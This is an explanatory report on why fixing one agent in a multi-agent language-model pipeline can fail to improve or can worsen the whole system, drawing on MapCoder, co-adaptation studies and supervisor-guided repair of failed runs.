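# Cross-Agent Consistency in Multi-Agent LLM Systems: Why Local Fixes Fail and How Supervisors Target Repairs

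## What is a multi-agent pipeline, and when are its agents consistent?

A multi-agent pipeline is an AI system in which several language models, or several copies of one model, work on a task in stages, each building on text from earlier stages. These models are called agents. (A language model is a neural network that generates text in response to an input text, the prompt.) Researchers have built such pipelines to solve programming puzzles, write financial reports and process insurance claims. Cross-agent consistency means that the agents' outputs fit together so that the whole task succeeds. A pipeline can fail even when each agent's output looks right by itself, and improving a single agent may then leave the final result no better or make it worse. Researchers are therefore interested in supervisors, which are models that read the record of an entire run, decide where it went wrong and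 direct a correction there.

In this report, an agent is a language model with one role and its own instructions. Some agents also have their own tools or their own trained weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. An agent is upstream of a stage if its output flows into that stage, and downstream if it uses that stage's output.

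Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, a survey of methods for tuning such systems, draw a pipeline as a directed graph. Each node is an operation, such as a call to a language model, a document search or the execution of a program, and each arrow carries one node's output into another node's input. Node $i$ computes

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i)$$

where $X_i$ is the input, joined together from the outputs of the nodes that feed it, $Y_i$ is the output, and $\Theta_i$ stands for the node's parameters. Some parameters are textual, chiefly the prompt, and others are numerical, chiefly the weights. The equation already contains the difficulty that occupies people who debug these systems. A bad $Y_i$ can come from bad parameters at node $i$ or from a bad $X_i$, and somebody who looks only at $Y_i$ may be unable to tell which.

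### The four agents of MapCoder

*MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) presents a four-agent pipeline for competitive programming. Each problem has a plain-language description, a few sample inputs with their correct outputs, and a larger set of tests hidden from the solver.

The retrieval agent comes first. It is prompted to recall a handful of similar problems from the model's training, rather than search a database, and to give code and a plan for each. It also names the algorithm that the new problem calls for. The planning agent uses each example to generate a separate plan for the original problem, and a further prompt produces a confidence score for each plan. The coding agent turns the problem and the highest-scoring plan into a program, which the system runs on the sample inputs. If the program passes every sample, it is the final answer. Otherwise, the debugging agent uses the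 plan and the failed samples to revise the program, up to a fixed number of times. If the program still fails, the system returns to the coding step with the next-highest-scoring plan.

Across the experiments of Islam and colleagues, MapCoder made an average of 16.7 model calls per problem, compared with one for direct prompting. With MapCoder, GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 28.5% of the problems in the CodeContests benchmark, up from 12.1% with direct prompting.

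A multi-agent pipeline does not always outperform a single model. In *MapCoder-Lite*, Lee, Cho and Choi (2025) ran the same four roles on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about seven billion weights. The pipeline solved 14 of 106 problems on the xCodeEval benchmark, while the model alone solved 20. This was partly due to formatting errors. The retrieval and planning agents must wrap their output in tags so that the next stage can extract it, but the small model often omitted or misplaced the tags, which could keep a sensible plan from reaching the coding agent. Lee, Cho and Choi counted 29 format failures over the 106 problems.

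A trajectory is the full record of one run. For MapCoder, it contains the recalled problems, the plans with their scores, every version of the program, the results on the samples, and the verdict of the hidden tests. A segment is the part of the trajectory that one agent or one step contributed. End-to-end success depends only on whether the program passes the hidden tests, not on the quality of the plan behind it.

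### One failure, three possible culprits

Lee, Cho and Choi write that agents lack "cross-agent consistency" when each has learned its role in isolation. A workable definition of consistency is that each agent's output looks right by itself and the outputs fit together so that the whole task succeeds. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing failed runs, describes how agents can each complete their assigned work while the combined result leaves part of the user's request unresolved.

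An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a problem gives a list of daily temperatures and asks for the length of the longest unbroken stretch of rising values. The sample input is 3, 5, 6, 2, and the correct answer is 3. The planning agent writes a plan that starts a counter at 1 and adds 1 whenever a value is higher than the one before it. Whenever a value is not higher, the plan compares the counter with the best result so far, keeps the larger, and resets the counter to 1. At the end of the list, it prints the best result.

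The coding agent turns this into a program line by line. On the sample, the counter reaches 3, the drop from 6 to 2 triggers the comparison, and the program prints 3. The sample passes, so the debugging agent never runs. Then a hidden test supplies 4, 1, 2, 3. The last rising stretch reaches the end of the list, so no drop triggers a second comparison, and the program prints 1 instead of 3.

The plan seems to be at fault, but a different run could have produced exactly the same program. The plan could be "find the length of every rising stretch and print the largest", which is correct, while the coding agent places the comparison only in the branch that handles a drop. The coding agent would then have introduced the fault. The fault could also start one stage before the plan, when the retrieval agent recalls a similar problem in which every list of positive numbers ends with a zero as a marker.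 In that problem a drop always closes the last stretch, so the recalled plan is correct, but the planning agent carries it over to a problem that has no marker.

All three runs produce the same test log, "expected 3, got 1". An engineer can tell the runs apart only by reading the earlier parts of each trajectory, and even then engineers could disagree about which agent is at fault. In the run with the faulty plan, the coding agent had the problem description in its input and might have added the missing comparison, so it could be blamed too.

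Real trajectories contain both kinds of mistake. In one example from Lee, Cho and Choi, the task required a number to be even and greater than 2, but the model's plan covered only evenness. In another, the input had three values on separate lines, but the program tried to read them all from one line. Both mistakes show up as a program that fails its tests.

The invented example also shows that consistency requires more than agreement. In the first run, the code matched the plan exactly, so a checker that compared the two would have found nothing wrong, and the program would still have failed. The definition has to refer to the outcome because agents can agree with one another and still fail at the task.

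### Four stages at 90%

How often should a four-stage pipeline succeed if each stage is right 90% of the time? If the stages fail independently, and if one failure is enough to ruin the run, the probabilities multiply:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.6561$$

So about 66% of runs succeed. In general, $n$ stages that are each right with probability $p$ all succeed with probability $p^n$. Ten stages at 90% all succeed only 35% of the time, and a four-stage pipeline needs about 97.4% at every stage to reach 90% overall. Making one of the four 90% stages perfect raises the overall success rate from 66% to 73%. Under this formula, improving a stage can't lower the overall success rate.

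*Maat* (Elina, 2026), a paper on checking the handoffs between agents, gives the same formula but calls it "useful only as intuition", because downstream agents reuse upstream agents' output, so their errors are not independent. If a run still succeeds exactly when all four stages are right, but errors need not be independent, the success rate can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if the stages always fail on different problems, since their four 10% failure rates then add up to 40%, and 90% if they always fail on the same ones.

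Agents that run on one model probably sit nearer the upper end, since a model that fails on a problem in one role is likely to fail on it in another. They are also poor checks on one another, because agents built on the same model share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting an erroneous input (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

A run can survive a wrong stage too, because later stages can absorb an error. MapCoder's coding agent receives the original problem alongside the plan, so it can depart from a bad plan. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that later stages recover far better from an early fault when their input includes the original problem. But later stages can also enlarge an error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traced, stage by stage, how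 a wrong figure in a financial pipeline becomes a wrong percentage and then confident prose. A later agent may also replace a correct intermediate result with a wrong one. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) observed both this and successful corrections.

A slightly better formula makes room for this. Let $q$ be the probability that the first stage is right, $a$ the probability that the rest of the pipeline succeeds after a right first stage, and $r$ the probability that it succeeds after a wrong one. Then

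$$P(\text{success}) = qa + (1 - q)r$$

The simple product sets $r$ to zero. With $q$ at 0.9 and $a$ at 0.729 (three further stages at 90%), it gives 66%. If the later stages recover from half of the bad starts, so that $r$ is 0.5, the total rises to about 71%. The more important difference from the simple product is that $a$ and $r$ depend on the first stage's outputs, so changing the first agent can change them. The expression allows a change that raises $q$ to lower $a$. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when interacting agents amplify errors and when they dampen them.

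### Repair, patch and retraining

An engineer can respond to the plan that left out the final comparison in several quite different ways, and people often call all of them "fixes".

A repair replaces the faulty output only in the current run. The planning agent generates a new plan, perhaps with a hint that a stretch may last until the end of the list, and the coding agent writes a new program from it. The planning agent itself doesn't change, so it may make the same mistake in a later run. In the notation of Lee, Yi and colleagues, a repair changes $Y_i$ but not $\Theta_i$.

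A patch is a lasting change to an agent's prompt or instructions, the textual part of $\Theta_i$. Here it might add a line to the planning prompt telling the agent to "check what happens at the last element of the input". That line stays in the prompt for every later problem, including the many for which the old prompt worked. Retraining is also lasting, but it changes the weights, which people can't read the way they read a sentence.

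The distinction matters most in testing. An engineer can judge a repair by rerunning the tests for the one problem, but judging a patch or a retrained agent requires a large set of other problems, because a change that fixes this run may break runs that used to succeed. Another option is resampling, which means running the same system again without any diagnosis and keeping a different random outcome. This sometimes works, so a repair has to do better than resampling to justify the extra work.

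The terms "repair" and "patch" have no standard meaning. Barrak counts a "repair" whenever a later agent corrects an earlier agent's answer during a normal run, and programmers call almost any code edit a "patch".

Retraining an agent usually means fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on a modest set of examples of the behaviour they want. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so a pipeline with four fully fine-tuned agents has to store four complete models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves far fewer weights to train and store for each agent because it freezes the original model and trains only small add-ons called adapters. Where the model multiplies its input by a large weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, and training changes only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it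 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, so together they hold about 262,000.

Lee, Cho and Choi gave each MapCoder agent an adapter of this rank on top of a single frozen Qwen2.5-7B. Each adapter has 20.19 million trainable parameters, compared with 7,616 million for full fine-tuning. To switch from planning to coding, the system swaps adapters and keeps the same model in memory. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and fall behind once the data exceed what the adapter can hold. MapCoder-Lite's training sets are small by that standard, with roughly 1,100 to 4,200 examples per agent.

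Separate adapters also let an engineer retrain the planning agent without changing the coding agent's weights. But the coding agent will then receive different plans, so the success rate measured on the old plans may no longer apply.

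## How can improving one agent make the whole system fail more often?

Engineers ran into this problem before they began to chain language models together. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that when separately trained models feed each other information, as in the software of a self-driving car, improving one model can make the whole system worse. Sometimes the damage remains even after engineers retrain every model downstream of the improved one.

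Wu and colleagues call this a self-defeating improvement. In their setting each model has a fixed test of its own, scored by a loss, a number that is lower for better outputs. Engineers replace an upstream model with a version that has a lower loss on its own test. They then retrain the downstream models on the new outputs, with the same training method as before. The improvement is self-defeating if at least one downstream model still ends up with a higher loss on its own test. (Readers who look up the definition should go by the prose. The formula printed beside it, read literally, describes a downstream model that gets better.)

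This standard is demanding because the problem must persist after retraining. People who edit a planning agent's prompt rarely retrain the coding agent afterwards, so much of the trouble in language-agent pipelines is milder and might be fixed by retraining, though the name fits it too.

Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem because its parts have specifications. If a programmer replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one, both return the same sorted list, and the rest of the program works as before. A trained model has no such specification. Its outputs have a typical length, format and set of mistakes, and downstream models come to depend on these even though nobody decided they should. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this entanglement and summarize it as "changing anything changes everything". In their example,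 a model has many input features, and a shift in the values of one may change the weights of all the others when the model is retrained.

*Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) points out that pipelines of language models usually define the requirements for a hand-off in prompt templates and improvised checks. Someone who edits one prompt therefore has no list of the other prompts that rely on its output.

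### Where the extra errors come from

Take an upstream model $v$ and a downstream model $w$ that reads its output, and write $\ell$ for the average loss on the downstream task. Wu and colleagues compare the $w$ that training actually produced with three better ones. The first, $w^*$, is the best conceivable model for the task, with no obligation to go through $v$ at all. Next comes $w^\dagger$, the best conceivable model that has to work from $v$'s output. Last is $w^\dagger_H$, the best model of the particular type that the engineers are using. The downstream model's excess loss then splits into three parts:

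$$\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger_H \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger_H \circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}$$

Here $w \circ v$ means that $w$ works on the output of $v$. The equation always holds because the inner terms cancel. A self-defeating improvement raises the left-hand side, so it must raise at least one of the three parts on the right.

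Upstream error is the extra error that even an ideal reader would make because it has to work from $v$'s output. It rises when $v$'s own test favors something the downstream task doesn't need, or leaves out something it does. Suppose one image model tells cats from dogs, and a second model uses the first's internal description of each image to tell dog breeds apart. The first task gets easier if all dogs receive nearly the same description, but the descriptions then lose the information about breed, and retraining the second model can't recover it. With language agents, an edit might make a research agent's summaries more readable by dropping page numbers that the next agent has to cite.

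Downstream approximation error depends on the type of model engineers chose for $w$. In an illustration by Wu and colleagues, $v$ places each example at a point on a plane, and $w$ has to separate the red points from the green ones with a straight line. An improved $v$ puts the points closer to their true positions, but those positions require a curved boundary, and the old, less accurate ones were easier to separate with a line. A small coding model could have the same problem if it can follow crude plans but not better, more intricate ones.

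Downstream estimation error is the part that a better search for $w$ would remove. In a second illustration, $w$ can fit curves but has only six labelled examples. After $v$ improves, a good curve still exists, but it is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it. For language agents this may be the most important of the three errors, because engineers who leave the downstream agent unchanged skip the search. The old coding agent may be much worse than the best available agent for the new plans, and that entire gap counts as estimation error.

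Another kind of error appears when $w$ reads from two upstream models, $u$ and $v$. The best $v$ then depends on what $u$ does, and Wu and colleagues call the error from a mismatch between them the upstream compatibility error. Suppose that one agent's cost estimates run 10% high, another's run 10% low, and a third agent averages them, so their errors cancel. Correcting only the agent that runs high makes the average 5% too low. Retraining would soon fix such a steady bias, but it helps less in one of the cases that Wu and colleagues construct, where the improved $u$ gives exactly the same outputs as $v$. Each is now as accurate as the better of the two used to be, but the second input no longer gives $w$ any extra information. An engineer could cause the same problem by switching the weaker of two reviewing agents to the model that the stronger one already uses.

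### A better depth map and worse detectors

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system that a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road. An upstream model estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far that part of the scene shifts between the two images. Nearer objects shift more, and depth equals a constant divided by disparity. A fixed program converts the disparities into a 3D point cloud. Two downstream detectors use the images and the point cloud, one to detect cars and the other to detect pedestrians.

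The researchers trained the old version of the disparity model to minimise errors in depth and the new version to minimise errors in disparity, which the model's own test also measures. The new version had a lower test error (1.21 instead of 1.28), but detectors trained on its outputs performed worse than those trained on the old version's. Average precision for cars (a score out of 100, higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with a detector design called Point-RCNN, and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another called Frustum PointNet.

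Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a larger depth error for distant objects. Suppose the constant is 400. An object with a disparity of 40 is 10 metres away, and a one-pixel mistake puts it at about 10.3 metres. An object with a disparity of 8 is 50 metres away, and the same mistake puts it at about 57 metres. Training on depth therefore penalizes mistakes about distant objects heavily, while training on disparity weights every pixel equally. The new model's error was lower within 20 metres (1.21 instead of 1.32) but higher beyond that (1.2 instead of about 1.1). Most cars on the road are fairly far away, so the car detector got worse overall. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error.

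Pedestrian detection should have improved, because its test counts only people within 20 metres, where the new disparities are more accurate. But Point-RCNN's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, while Frustum PointNet's stayed at about 43. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included people at all distances. The data for distant people had become noisier, which may have made it harder for the detector to learn what a person looks like. When they removed everyone beyond 20 metres from the training data and retrained the detectors, the new disparity model scored higher than the old one, by 34.20 to 30.53 with Point-RCNN and by 46.14 to 44.10 with Frustum PointNet.

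This is a good test of the explanation because it changes only the downstream training data, and the effect reverses. The recovery was incomplete, since Point-RCNN's 34.20 is only about level with its original 34.42. The drop for cars is about one point, in tables without error bars, so the pedestrian result is the stronger evidence. More accurate disparities can still help the detectors. With the true disparities, Point-RCNN's score for cars rose to 68.06. This particular improvement made the disparities more accurate in the wrong places.

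*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes an older case, from work by Nushi and colleagues, that involved no retraining. An object detector lists what it finds in a photograph, and a language model helps turn the list into a caption. A simple correction to the list deleted a computer that wasn't in the photograph and gave full confidence to the objects that were. The caption got worse because it now described a person wearing glasses, although the detector had not found a person.

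### A coder that undoes its planner's mistakes

An invented example shows how this could happen with two language agents. A planning agent and a coding agent have to add up the first three values in the list 4, 1, 2, 3, which gives 7. Python numbers list positions from 0. The planner's instructions tell it to count from 0 too, but it usually counts from 1 and writes "add the values at positions 1, 2 and 3". In Python's numbering, those positions hold 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6.

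The coding agent has learned to subtract 1 from every position in a plan. Its engineers fine-tuned it on runs that had passed their tests, and in most of those runs the plan was off by one but the code was still right. Given this plan, the agent adds up positions 0, 1 and 2 and gets 7.

Then someone notices the planner's mistake and patches its prompt. The planner now writes "positions 0, 1 and 2", which is correct. The coder still subtracts 1, so it adds up positions −1, 0 and 1. Python treats position −1 as the last item in the list, so the program doesn't crash and returns 3 + 4 + 1 = 8.

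Co-adaptation is the name for this reliance of one component on the habits of its neighbours, including their errors. The formula $P = qa + (1 - q)r$ shows what it can cost. Suppose that 30% of the plans number their positions correctly ($q = 0.3$), that the pipeline succeeds on 40% of those ($a = 0.4$), because the coder sometimes notices from the problem description that it shouldn't subtract, and that it succeeds on 90% of the others ($r = 0.9$). The pipeline then solves

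$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.75$$

of the problems. If the patch raises $q$ to 0.9 and the coder stays the same, it solves

$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.45.$$

The patch triples the number of correct plans, but the pipeline's solve rate falls by 30 percentage points. Retraining the coder on the new plans would presumably stop it from subtracting, so the example doesn't meet Wu and colleagues' strict definition, but until then the patched system performs worse than the original.

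With $a$ and $r$ fixed, a better planner hurts the system only if the coder does better with wrong plans than with right ones. That should be unusual, so harm probably comes more often from a fall in $a$.

 

If an edit raises $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 but makes the plans so long that $a$ falls from 0.9 to 0.75, then with $r$ at 0.3 the success rate drops from 78% to 70.5%.

### Five corrections for a router

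Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, measured what happens when engineers find and patch the module that causes the most failures. Their pipeline handles retail customer-service requests from the τ-bench benchmark. It has four modules, each a separate call to the same language model. A query rewriter restates the customer's message. A planner identifies the customer's intention and extracts details such as the order number. A router chooses a tool, such as the one that cancels an order, and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool, and a response generator writes the reply.

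Yoon and Kim needed a number for how badly a run had gone. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reference output for every module. Gemini 2.5 Flash then acted as a judge, comparing each module's actual output with the reference and giving it a severity between 0 (no fault) and 0.99. The failure index combines the four severities:

$$F = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log(1 - \text{sev}_i)$$

For instance, severities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.3 contribute 0.11, 0.22, 3.00 and 0.36, so $F$ is about 3.7. One serious fault outweighs several mild ones. A lower $F$ is better. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the average $F$ on the 111 test tasks was 3.687.

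The failure index $F$ includes faults that never reach the customer, so it differs from end-to-end success. It does track whether the router named the right tool, which can be checked without a judge. On the test tasks, $F$ averaged 1.87 when the router was right and 4.69 when it wasn't.

To measure blame, Yoon and Kim took 500 separate training tasks, replaced one module's output with the reference, reran the modules after it and recorded how far $F$ fell. Replacing the router's output lowered $F$ the most, by 1.018. The router also ranked first when they repeated the diagnosis with two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-32b.

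They then patched each module by adding its five training tasks with the most severe faults to its prompt as worked corrections, each with the input, the wrong output and the right output. The module's instructions stayed the same. In one of the router's corrections, a customer wants to change a shipping address, but the router has called the tool for changing the items in the order. The table gives the blame for each module and the change in $F$ after patching it, so a positive number in the last three columns means the pipeline got worse.

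| Module | Blame, gpt-4o-mini | Patch, gpt-4o-mini | Patch, Llama 4 Scout | Patch, Qwen3-32b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | −0.191 | −0.402 | −0.659 |
| Planner | 0.817 | −0.043 | −0.053 | not tested |
| Router | 1.018 | +0.243 | −0.013 | +0.683 |
| Response generator | 0.589 | −0.024 | −0.094 | not tested |

Patching the router, the module with the most blame, gave the worst results, while patching the rewriter, which had the least blame, gave the best. The router's patch did real harm on gpt-4o-mini and Qwen3-32b but had almost no effect on Llama 4 Scout. The rewriter's gain on gpt-4o-mini is not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.086 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the difference between the two patches is (p = 0.008). The study therefore gives good evidence that this patch worked better on the rewriter than on the router, but much weaker evidence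 that patching the rewriter is worth doing.

Yoon and Kim also tried replacing the router's output on the test tasks with the correct action. This lowered $F$ by 2.007 on gpt-4o-mini and by 1.795 on Llama 4 Scout, far more than any patch. Some of that drop is automatic, because $F$ includes the router's own severity, which is zero for a reference output. In the example with four severities, correcting the router takes $F$ from 3.7 to 0.7 even if the customer receives the same reply. Still, correcting the output removed the fault from the current run, while a patch containing five lessons about faults of that kind made later runs worse. The repair also used a right answer that somebody had already worked out, which a supervisor normally doesn't have.

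### Is co-adaptation to blame?

Yoon and Kim think the modules after the router have adjusted to its usual mistakes, so a corrected router gives them output they can't handle. They call this account the Linguistic Contract. It would make the pipeline a real version of the off-by-one coder, but the evidence is thin, and several of their own results fit a simpler explanation better.

The patched router named the right tool less often. Its hit rate fell from 37.8% to 33.3% on gpt-4o-mini (from 42 to 37 of 111 tasks) and from 44.9% to 24.5% on Qwen3-32b (from 22 to 12 of 49). If co-adaptation caused the harm, the router should have done its own job better while the modules after it did worse. But the router did worse by hit rate, the only measure that doesn't depend on a judge, and picking the wrong tool more often will cause more failures whatever the response generator has got used to. The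 router also has to fill in the tool's arguments, and the patch may have helped with those.

Yoon and Kim's proxy for co-adaptation has a different problem. They replace the rewriter's and planner's outputs with references, so that the router has clean input, and then compare two reruns, one where the router produces a new output from that input and one where its old output stays in place. A task counts towards co-adaptation if the new output gives a clearly lower $F$ than the old one. This happened on 98.2% of tasks with gpt-4o-mini, 96.0% with Qwen3-32b, and none with Llama 4 Scout, which matches the pattern of harm from the patch.

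This comparison measures how much the router benefits from cleaner input, but the explanation depends on whether the response generator relies on the router's errors. If anything, a router that had adapted to a messy planner should do worse with a clean one, and with gpt-4o-mini this happened on only 2 of 500 tasks. The proxy also nearly duplicates the diagnosis, with an average of −1.014 for the router against a blame score of 1.018. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that both come from the same data and that establishing a mechanism would require an independent measure. A match across three models on this proxy is therefore weak evidence for the explanation.

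Yoon and Kim also tried other changes to the router. New instructions written by GPT-5 changed $F$ by −0.014, and moving the router to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, made no real difference either. If the response generator depended on the router's errors, it's hard to see why these changes were harmless, and even harder to see why perfectly correct actions gave the biggest improvement. They conclude that only patches made of correction examples cause the harm. That seems right, but it suggests a problem with the examples more than with the downstream modules.

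The examples may have misled the router. On the training tasks, gpt-4o-mini named the right first tool 97.6% of the time, which leaves about a dozen failures, and all five of the router's corrections were about choosing the wrong tool. On the test tasks, it named the right first tool only 37.8% of the time. Five rare mistakes on easy tasks are probably a poor guide to a much harder set. Yoon and Kim reused gpt-4o-mini's corrections for Qwen3-32b, so Qwen3-32b was given corrections for another model's mistakes, and its performance fell the most. Nobody has tested this explanation directly either.

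The evidence for this harm is limited. Yoon and Kim tested the patches on one pipeline in one domain and scored only the first action in each conversation, although real service requests take many turns. When GPT-4o rescored 50 of the tasks, its scores agreed well with the original judge's overall but poorly on the router, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.128 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). One reason is that both judges gave most router outputs a severity near 0.95, which left little variation for alpha to measure agreement on. All three patched models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

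Co-adaptation may still matter in other pipelines, especially where engineers have trained one agent on another's outputs, which nobody had done here. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that an output's value depends on which model uses it. It found that the repair that most helped a 7-billion-parameter model was often not the best one for a 14-billion-parameter model continuing from the same point.

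### How often do local improvements backfire?

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a sensible local fix that lowers the final score. In its mathematics pipelines, each stage normally receives only the previous stage's output. One pipeline loses information at a single hand-off, where one stage passes on the numbers and the question but not how the numbers relate. If an engineer could give the original problem to only one later stage, an early one would seem the obvious choice, because every stage after it builds on its work.

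On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, showing the problem to the stage before the lossy hand-off lowered final accuracy on all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points (1 to 14 of 200 problems). Showing it to the stage after the hand-off worked better on all seven. With the open model gemma-3-12B, the early fix lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while the late fix raised it by 23.5. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, the early fix lowered accuracy on only three of the seven models. These scores measure only the final answers, so the early stage's own output may still have improved. But they do show that giving an agent more information can make the system less accurate when the next hand-off discards most of that information.

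*IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough base rate for such cases. The experiments used six workflows with 20 agents in total, all running on a small model, and moved one agent at a time to each of five stronger models. Eight of these 100 upgrades lowered the final score, by at most 1.4 points. All eight were to agents that combine or vote on candidate answers. Some of the drops were negligible. The smallest in one workflow, 0.23 points, was a single answer out of 430 (86 test problems, each run five times). Optimising one agent's prompt lowered the score for 4 of the 20 agents, by about one point at most.

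*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) bases its method on the idea that improving a module usually improves the final result. Figures from Mao and colleagues support this for model upgrades, but less so for patches, which failed more often. Patches can also change what an agent passes on in ways that a stronger model with the same prompt may not.

Blame for a failure is a useful but imperfect guide to which agent to improve. Mao and colleagues used six failure-attribution methods to choose an agent for prompt optimisation. Optimising the chosen agent raised the final score by an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the method, compared with 1.9 for an agent picked at random. Their own method, which measures how strongly the final score responds to changes in each agent's prompt, raised it by 3.8. *Agents that Matter* (2026) similarly reports that optimising the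 prompts of the agents whose removal did the most damage helped, but choosing agents by the effect of changing their prompts helped more.

### Adding components

Adding a component can also lower the score. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. Each was a block of text in a single agent's prompt. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five, averaged over ten runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best combination, which had three components, solved 43%, while all five together solved 24%.

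Liu calls this cross-component interference but has not confirmed what causes it. The name may overstate the role of interactions, because a formula that only adds up each component's separate effect predicted the HotpotQA scores better than one that also included interactions between pairs. Planning lowered the score on average across all the combinations, so part of the problem may be that some components were unhelpful in themselves.

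How agents exchange information can matter more than how many there are. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) ran a five-role pipeline on Qwen2.5-7B. The model alone solved 75.0% of GSM8K problems. The pipeline solved 45.0% when its agents exchanged JSON-structured data and 82.0% when they exchanged plain text.

Extra components seem to hurt stronger models less. In Liu's HotpotQA tests, the best combination of components beat the full set by 32% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 19% on the 70-billion-parameter version, though the larger model had only one run. On Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination Liu tried scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components made almost no difference.

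## How does a supervisor find the faulty agent and regenerate only its output?

In MapCoder-Lite, Lee, Cho and Choi try to train single agents without the problem that Yoon and Kim encountered. A supervisor model, DeepSeek-V3, reads each failed run and decides which agent should try again. Lee, Cho and Choi count the corrected plan or program as an improvement only if the whole run then passes its tests. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, nearly ninety times as many as Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for all the agents.

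MapCoder-Lite uses its supervisor only to create training data. The finished system, a small model with four adapters, solves new problems without the supervisor. The paper therefore tests whether a small model can learn from supervised repairs, but not whether a supervisor can repair a failing run while the system is in use.

### One failed run, from start to finish

In an example from Lee, Cho and Choi, the task is a contest problem: find how many teams of four can be formed from $a$ programmers and $b$ mathematicians if every team needs at least one of each. The small model first works through the retrieval, planning and coding stages alone. Its plan is wrongly based on teams of three and divides the smaller of $a$ and $b$ by 3. With five programmers and five mathematicians, this gives one team, but the right answer is two.

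The program fails its tests, so the system sends the trajectory to the supervisor, DeepSeek-V3. The supervisor identifies the planning agent as the source of the error, explains the mistake and suggests setting the number of teams to the smallest of $a$, $b$ and $(a + b)/4$ rounded down. The planning agent writes a new plan using this feedback, and the system tests the result again. If every test passes, the plan becomes a training example for the planning agent and the program becomes one for the coding agent.

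The researchers leave the feedback out of the stored examples, so the planning example contains only the planning agent's normal input, followed by the corrected plan. The trained agent won't receive feedback on new problems, so it has to learn to write a good plan from the problem alone. SiriuS, an earlier method, also trains agents on repaired trajectories.

Lee, Cho and Choi write that only the blamed agent regenerates its output, but any agents that depend on that output must rerun too. The paper doesn't mention rerunning the coding agent after a new plan, but that agent must write a new program, because the old one came from the old plan and would fail in the same way if tested again. If the retrieval agent is at fault, the planning and coding agents must both rerun. The method keeps the output of the agents that ran before the faulty one, so it saves the most work when the coding agent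 is at fault. When the retrieval agent is at fault, it saves no work, and the run differs from a fresh start only in the feedback.

Lee, Cho and Choi use the supervisor only on problems that a strong model solved and the small model failed, which keeps it from wasting effort on problems that may be out of reach. The loop produced about 1,100 examples each for the planning and coding agents, but the paper doesn't report how many failed runs the supervisor read to produce them. That number matters because a supervisor that repairs 80% of failed runs is probably diagnosing them well, while one that repairs 10% might be doing little better than a second attempt.

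### Whom to blame when two agents could have prevented the failure

The supervisor's prompt contains the problem, the retrieved algorithm, the plan, the code and the test log. From these, the supervisor identifies which agents are at fault, explains why, and makes a suggestion for each one. It chooses among the retrieval, planning and coding agents, since the debugging agent takes no part in this loop.

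In the example of the rising temperatures, an engineer could blame either the planning agent or the coding agent. Lee, Cho and Choi require the supervisor to blame the earlier stage if its flawed output caused the later mistake, so the planning agent gets the blame. This rule is a choice about where to make the correction, and another team could reasonably choose differently. Correcting the plan gives the coding agent a sound input, but asking the coding agent to add the missing comparison would be quicker.

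The rule doesn't settle every case. In the version of that example where the mistake began with a recalled problem, the recalled solution was correct for its own problem, so it's unclear whether it counts as flawed. The prompt also has a separate place for the algorithm but not for the recalled problems, so the supervisor might be unable to trace the mistake back to them.

The supervisor's prompt allows it to name several agents, although Lee, Cho and Choi describe it as picking the one primarily responsible. They don't report how often it named more than one. If it often named all three, much of the "targeted" regeneration was a complete rerun with hints.

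Blaming the wrong agent does fairly little harm here. If DeepSeek-V3 makes this mistake, the new run will often fail again, and the researchers lose a training example. The failed run never enters the training set.

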